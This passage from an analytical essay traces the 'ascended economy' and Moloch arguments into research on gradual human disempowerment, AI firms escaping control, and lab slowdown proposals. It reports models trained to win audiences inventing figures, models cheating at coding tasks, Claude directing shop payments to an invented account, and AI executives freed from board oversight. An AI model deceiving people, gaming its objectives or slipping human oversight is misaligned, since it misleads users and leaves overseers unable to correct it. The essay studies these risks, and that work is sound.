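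He still thinks a collapse is unlikely. It would happen only if the owners ran out of things they want to buy and their savings also went uninvested. In a June 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel found the second condition especially implausible, since he couldn't see why owners of such capable AI would stop building data centres. Luca Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, take the danger more seriously. In their model, weak sales discourage firms from investing, and a slump follows if governments and central banks do nothing. Lower interest rates can turn the slump into a boom. If rates reach zero before they have fallen far enough, employment subsidies would help.

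So a slump is possible, but it's a weak reason to doubt that an ascended economy could happen. If investment replaces household spending, firms stay busy by buying machines that make more machines, as Alexander described. A stronger reason is that people still do much of the work, and machines can't keep producing more machines on their own until they do that work too. According to Trammell in the same interview, capital receives only about half the value of American computers and electronics once the whole supply chain is counted.

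### Can human shareholders keep control?

Until now, accumulating capital has also helped workers. As Trammell and Patel explain, a third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so more hammers lower the return on each hammer and raise the value of workers' labor. Robots that can do all the work would end this, and nearly all income would go to their owners. Many people own very little, and 42 percent of Americans held no stock in 2022. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with those who start richest, save most and invest for the highest long-run growth. People could remain the stockholders of last resort, as Alexander hoped, but there might be very few such stockholders.

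These savers also provide the motive missing from the steel-and-robots loop. In the interview, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend the money, but prefers to have it build more data centres. Trammell added that someone who never feels they have enough capital will save more than someone who does, and so will eventually own most of it. Imas objected that people usually want wealth for pleasure or admiration, and that past tycoons built libraries. Patel answered that they did so because they were going to die. Trammell said that heirs and foundations had spent the old fortunes before those fortunes could take over the economy, and that this might not happen if owners lived forever.

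Imas is probably right about most rich people, but the argument requires only a few exceptions. If the owners who want the most growth and the smallest payouts end up with nearly everything, the economy would behave much as Land hoped, with accumulation as its goal. This could happen while people still owned the shares and controlled the machines.

Governments could tax capital and share out the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in one respect, since high taxes would no longer discourage people from working. But investors could shift capital to countries with lower taxes. If capital earned 100 percent a year, they could have twice as much of it in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one within a year, just by redirecting new investment. At 5 percent, this would take about a decade. Robot factories might also operate in international waters or in space, where no country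 could tax them.

Alexander has since made fun of the fear that a few owners will take everything. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry about joining a "permanent underclass". He considers rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and limitless plenty. Even under oligarchs, he writes, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth. His serious point is that a small fraction of such a fortune could make everyone else rich. That eases the worry about poverty, but people who live on a gift have no say in what the economy does.

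A reply to such hopes, *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), argues that property rights are only as strong as the power behind them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold, and a superintelligence could likewise take shareholders' wealth or get them to sign it away legally. Alexander answered in the comments that if AI is misaligned, obviously nobody gets anything. But if AI systems follow their instructions as the companies intended, he thinks money could well keep its value, because the people in charge would be rich and nobody would have time to replace the existing order.

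### Why regulation becomes the alignment problem

Alexander had reached much the same point in *Ascended Economy?* by thinking about regulation. Companies have the simple goal of making money. People want them to do so without poisoning rivers or corrupting politicians, which is harder to measure. Governments try to make companies behave this way with rules, and companies look for loopholes or take over the regulators. An ascended corporation would do the same more intelligently, with only the scruples its programmers had given it.

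Alexander's example of a firm that governments couldn't regulate is an automated Uber. If a government banned the company, somebody could write another ride-hailing app that took payment in Bitcoin. The app would use a little of each fare to pay anyone who supplied its computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but he argues that they couldn't destroy the business without arresting every driver and passenger.

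This overstates the difficulty. Cars are easy to see and stop, and heavy fines for some drivers would scare off many others. Software that nobody owns also depends on people who agree to run it. Less than three weeks after Alexander's post, an attacker took about a third of the DAO's money, and the following month most of Ethereum's users adopted a change to its records that let investors recover it.

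An ascended corporation would pave over the Amazon rainforest if that were profitable. Its programmers could tell it to obey local law, and Brazil could ban the paving, but the corporation would still have a financial reason to find a loophole or get the ban repealed. Alexander calls this a battle of wits with a superintelligence, which people would lose. Telling the firm to serve its shareholders' interests wouldn't help either if it took that goal literally. A program that maximises shareholder value might kill the shareholders if other automated firms would replace them as investors.

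To be safe, the corporation would have to care about the law's purpose, and getting a machine to care about that is the alignment problem. Alexander hopes that governments and charities might give every citizen shares in the ascended economy, and he thinks this would be a really good outcome for a while. But giving out shares would not change the firms' goals. He also wonders whether very intelligent firms might agree on laws among themselves to protect economic growth, and whether those laws would forbid killing everyone.

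By 2026 Alexander was more hopeful about rules. In his comments on *On Owning Galaxies*, he thought there was a strong possibility that companies would succeed in training AI to follow a written specification as they intended, including an instruction not to break national law. Another commenter replied that current models cheat at programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed their instructions. Alexander agreed that no existing method is fully reliable. His case for rules now depends on AI not looking for loopholes, whereas in 2016 he assumed it would.

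### Would the work itself be worth anything?

Alexander calls the ascended economy "utterly pointless", which assumes that nothing doing the work has a life worth caring about. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) disputed Alexander's similar verdict on ems whose employers had drugged and edited them to do nothing but work. Hanson thought Alexander seemed to see value only in leisure. He found this odd because Alexander was a full-time psychiatrist who also wrote long, careful essays, just the sort of worker an em economy would want to copy. Hanson added that many of the people society most admires are workaholics, and he couldn't see why equally devoted ems would be worthless.

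He also doubted that employers would gain by removing so much. Breaks make even motivated workers more productive. A wandering mind may notice a problem that a focused one misses, and workers who build good relationships often do better than those who only complete their tasks. Love and sex can help with those relationships. Human traits evolved because they helped people compete, so Hanson expected employers to repair and adapt them instead of starting again.

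A commenter on Hanson's post gave a reason to expect faster change. If a modified em does the same work with 10 percent less computing power, its copies can take over an industry, so researchers can earn a fortune by finding the next small saving. Hanson limited his claim to the early em era and offered no long-term assurances.

Hanson's reply works best for minds that begin as human brains, and the ascended economy doesn't need such minds. A machine built in some other way might have to search for hidden problems, but it could do so without daydreaming, and it might cooperate with other machines without being fond of them. Hanson's point about value still applies to such machines, though. If the robots making batteries for one another were conscious and enjoyed their work, their economy could have value even with no people in it.

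## How have AI researchers used and tested these arguments?

AI researchers took an interest in "Meditations on Moloch" almost at once. Before the end of 2014, Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford wrote that the institute might study the idea under a more respectable name, such as "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". Readers told him that economists already had words for much of it. Economists call harm that a business does to outsiders an externality, and Robert Frank had described positional arms races, in which universities or countries all spend more without changing their ranks.

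Armstrong doubted that competition must destroy everything else people value. If a politician can win on appearance alone, substance will disappear from campaigns, but if winning also takes at least a little substance, competition will preserve that amount. Much of the later work on AI is about whether competitors will still need people, as politicians in the second case still need some substance.

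In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells several versions of a well-known story about a "production web" of automated companies. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another. Either way, the companies come to trade mostly with one another, keep people content with cheap goods, and finally use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch argues that competitive pressure leads to the same ending regardless of who takes each step.

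Critch credits Alexander with the term "ascended economy" and cites both essays, but he doesn't say he took the story from them. He reports that colleagues who heard the story were reminded of Moloch. He also writes that the Moloch essay does not directly mention AI, but this is wrong, because the gardener Alexander hopes for in it is a superintelligence.

Readers asked Critch why a company whose AI obeys its shareholders would end up like this. He answered that boards would tell their automated chief executives to stop checking in with them because checking in slows a company down. Every board might wish that the others would stop too.

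### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of worry into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which also appeared as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The title refers to people losing their influence, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

They start by observing that large institutions currently serve people fairly well, and they give two reasons. First, people steer institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, institutions can't run without people's work and thought, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could.

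Their account of the economy is close to what Alexander wrote about the coffee plantation. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms have less reason to please people as workers or as customers. People also lose their part in companies' decisions.

The argument about the state is similar. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. It could become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no place for democratic participation.

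Culture is the least obvious case. People have always made the stories, customs and friendships that shape other people, and AI can now supply all of these, sometimes by exploiting human weaknesses. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, calls one of its arguments especially good: cultures have so far had to keep their members productive, and therefore alive, but once nobody needs human labour, a way of life that ruins people could spread as easily as one that sustains them.

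Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. If a government tries to protect jobs, companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on changing public opinion, and the looser rules they win bring in more profit. AI may also give the state far more influence over what its citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise against the companies or the state.

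All of this could happen without any AI disobeying people or plotting with other AIs. People who keep humans in charge of a firm, an office or a newsroom are outcompeted by people who don't, so even those who foresee the outcome are under pressure to give AI control. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and worldwide. They think it could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to live well.

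They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing the income that AI earns, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Is it still an alignment problem?

In "Ascended Economy?", Alexander concluded that regulating automated firms is essentially an alignment problem. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning keeping a whole society of people and machines responsive to human values.

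The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "alignment" has two meanings. Alexander's claim fails if an aligned AI is one that does what its owner wants. A mining company's AI can follow its orders perfectly while the company lobbies for the right to pollute, and many obedient AIs can serve owners who are all stuck in the same competition. The claim is much more plausible if an aligned AI is one that cares about people in general, but rival companies have little reason to build one, since customers will mostly pay for an AI that serves their own interests.

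In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz (2025) thought Kulveit and colleagues were too cautious. His doubts about very powerful AI had grown since 2019. He regarded disempowerment as the default outcome even if researchers solved alignment, and thought people were unlikely to survive it for long.

He divides the problem into two phases. In the first, people have to prevent catastrophic misuse and make AI obey its users. In the second, they have to stay in control of a world in which AI outperforms them at nearly everything. He imagines the second phase going as well as anyone could hope, with everyone having a loyal superintelligence. People will still get the best results by giving their AI a goal and some resources and then leaving it alone. Owners who insist on approving each step will lose to owners who don't, until hardly any human is making decisions.

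Mowshowitz doubts that taxation matters as much to representation as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. He thinks it matters more that people can strike, rebel or not be there to do the work. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and able to produce and fight. He also expects most proposed remedies to fail. A human overseer will approve whatever the AI suggests if they can't follow its reasoning and can expect to lose their job for slowing things down. His most hopeful idea is to align an AI first and then ask it how to solve the rest, which he says "could work" if nobody has taken an irreversible step by then.

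The economist Tyler Cowen, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes at length, called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was far from convinced. He asked when humans had ever been in control. He also pointed out that one person is already almost powerless against a united society, yet societies hardly ever unite to rob one person. AI systems in China and America seem to him just as unlikely to unite, so he expects "checks and balances forever".

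Mowshowitz answers that the paper never assumes AIs collude. The checks Cowen relies on have worked because the parties checking one another were human and wanted what humans want. Rivalry among AIs might not protect people, just as rivalry among people doesn't protect monkeys. This answers the point about collusion well, but much of Mowshowitz's case rests on his prediction that owners will set their AIs free and won't be able to take back control. He supports that prediction mainly with an argument about incentives, and owners could instead decide that an AI they can't recall is a bad investment.

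### Would people let it happen?

Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that scenarios of gradual decline show societies sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that the feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all make matters worse, but that societies also produce loops that counteract the decline, as when frightened people organise, vote or riot. He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail. The upheaval might therefore come before the technology that people fear, and it might lead to several different outcomes.

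This is the most damaging published objection, because people have the most power to resist at the start, while the economy still depends on them. It weakens the idea of a smooth decline that nobody interrupts more than it weakens the case that the underlying pressure exists. In one of his main historical examples, the development of modern weapons, Jedlička stresses that people chose at each stage whether to use what they had invented. They usually did, often because a rival might. Resistance also has to succeed in more than one country if firms can move to places that permit what others forbid.

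*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by lawyers, proposes a legal entity called an A-corp that would let AI agents hold assets and be held responsible for the harm they do. Critics fear that A-corps would come to control much of the economy. The paper responds that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI".

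*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes such replies as a shell game. An economist reasonably trusts the state to regulate the economy, and a political scientist reasonably trusts culture to restrain the state. But if every institution comes to depend less on people, passing the problem along puts more strain on whichever institution has to solve it in the end. Votes, for example, restrain a government only as long as somebody would make it leave office after losing.

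*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes the point. An AI that respects human property and contracts gains the value of future trade with humans but gives up what it could get by breaking the deal. The main theorem is that the gains from trade fall to zero as the AI stops depending on humans, so legal rights alone can't ensure that it keeps to the deal. The proof assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable. The paper acknowledges that if they aren't, a rich enough AI might keep humans comfortable because doing so would use so little of its wealth.

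### Models that compete for an audience

These arguments are about a future economy, but *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a small part of them in the laboratory. El and Zou, who cite Alexander's essay and took their title from it, asked whether a language model becomes less honest when training rewards it for beating a competitor.

They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They told it to stay true to the source. It wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, explained what they thought and picked a favourite. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning versions. A second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict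 the audience's comments.

El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new material. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the sales texts for misleading claims and the texts from the other two tasks for figures that weren't in the source. The results for text feedback follow.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
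|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one post, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. In a sales pitch, it described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone. Campaign statements also became more populist, with more talk of enemies such as "the radical progressive left".

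The clearest result is Qwen's on social media, where invented figures almost tripled while the model won more often. Llama also won more often there, but it invented fewer figures. The sales results are weaker than they first appear. Llama's share of misleading pitches rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, or about three more in a thousand, which is less than the variation among GPT-4o's three separate checks of the untrained pitches. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3 is the number of percentage points by which Llama's win rate exceeded 50 percent.

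The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, sex, education and income instead of by short biographies, training still made the models more successful. Misleading sales claims and populism still increased on average, but invented figures in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour on social media fell slightly.

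El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of Llama's sales texts to 38 real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56.2 percent of the time. So the trained model had learned to sell, at least to people who read two descriptions and say which would make them more likely to buy. The participants couldn't return a wrong watch case or leave a bad review, as a customer could, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrication.

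Their results support the first step of Alexander's argument, in which a competitor gains by giving something up, but only for some models and some kinds of dishonesty. They didn't test the later steps, in which rivals copy the winner and honest competitors disappear. They did run into one outside restraint when they tried to train an OpenAI model. OpenAI's system rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

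### An AI shopkeeper

Running a real business involves much more than writing a sales pitch. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

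People were still involved in all the shop's dealings with the outside world. Staff of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, stocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler, and nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic. With newer models and better tools, the shop was mostly making money by the end of 2025, so commercial skill can evidently improve quickly. But people still did the physical work, and the shop was nothing like a closed loop, because every purchase began with a person who wanted something.

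That could change if people let AI assistants do their shopping. El and Zou point out that a sales model would then have to persuade another model, and that training on simulated customers would be realistic preparation. People would still own the goods, but making the sale would not require understanding what a person finds convincing.

### The race between AI companies

Critch includes AI companies in his own example of competition that nobody controls. A company that keeps its safety standards while the others relax theirs falls behind. He cites a 2016 paper by Armstrong for this, and notes later research showing that industries have sometimes raced to the top or settled in the middle. Whether AI is a multipolar trap therefore depends on what the companies would do if they could all slow down together.

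By late 2026 several leaders of AI companies said they would like to slow down. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and according to Axios (December 2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him.

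One company can do little to slow AI on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Anthropic is much like a fish farmer who runs a filter while his neighbours keep polluting.

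Amodei therefore wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like the fine in the farmers' contract, it would apply to everyone at once, or at least everyone an American court can reach. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Leading companies may gain from rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet, so their support for a slowdown doesn't prove that they are trapped by competition.

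OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported in November 2026. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expected companies to put more effort into this kind of training, which could let them all keep racing without breaking the agreement.
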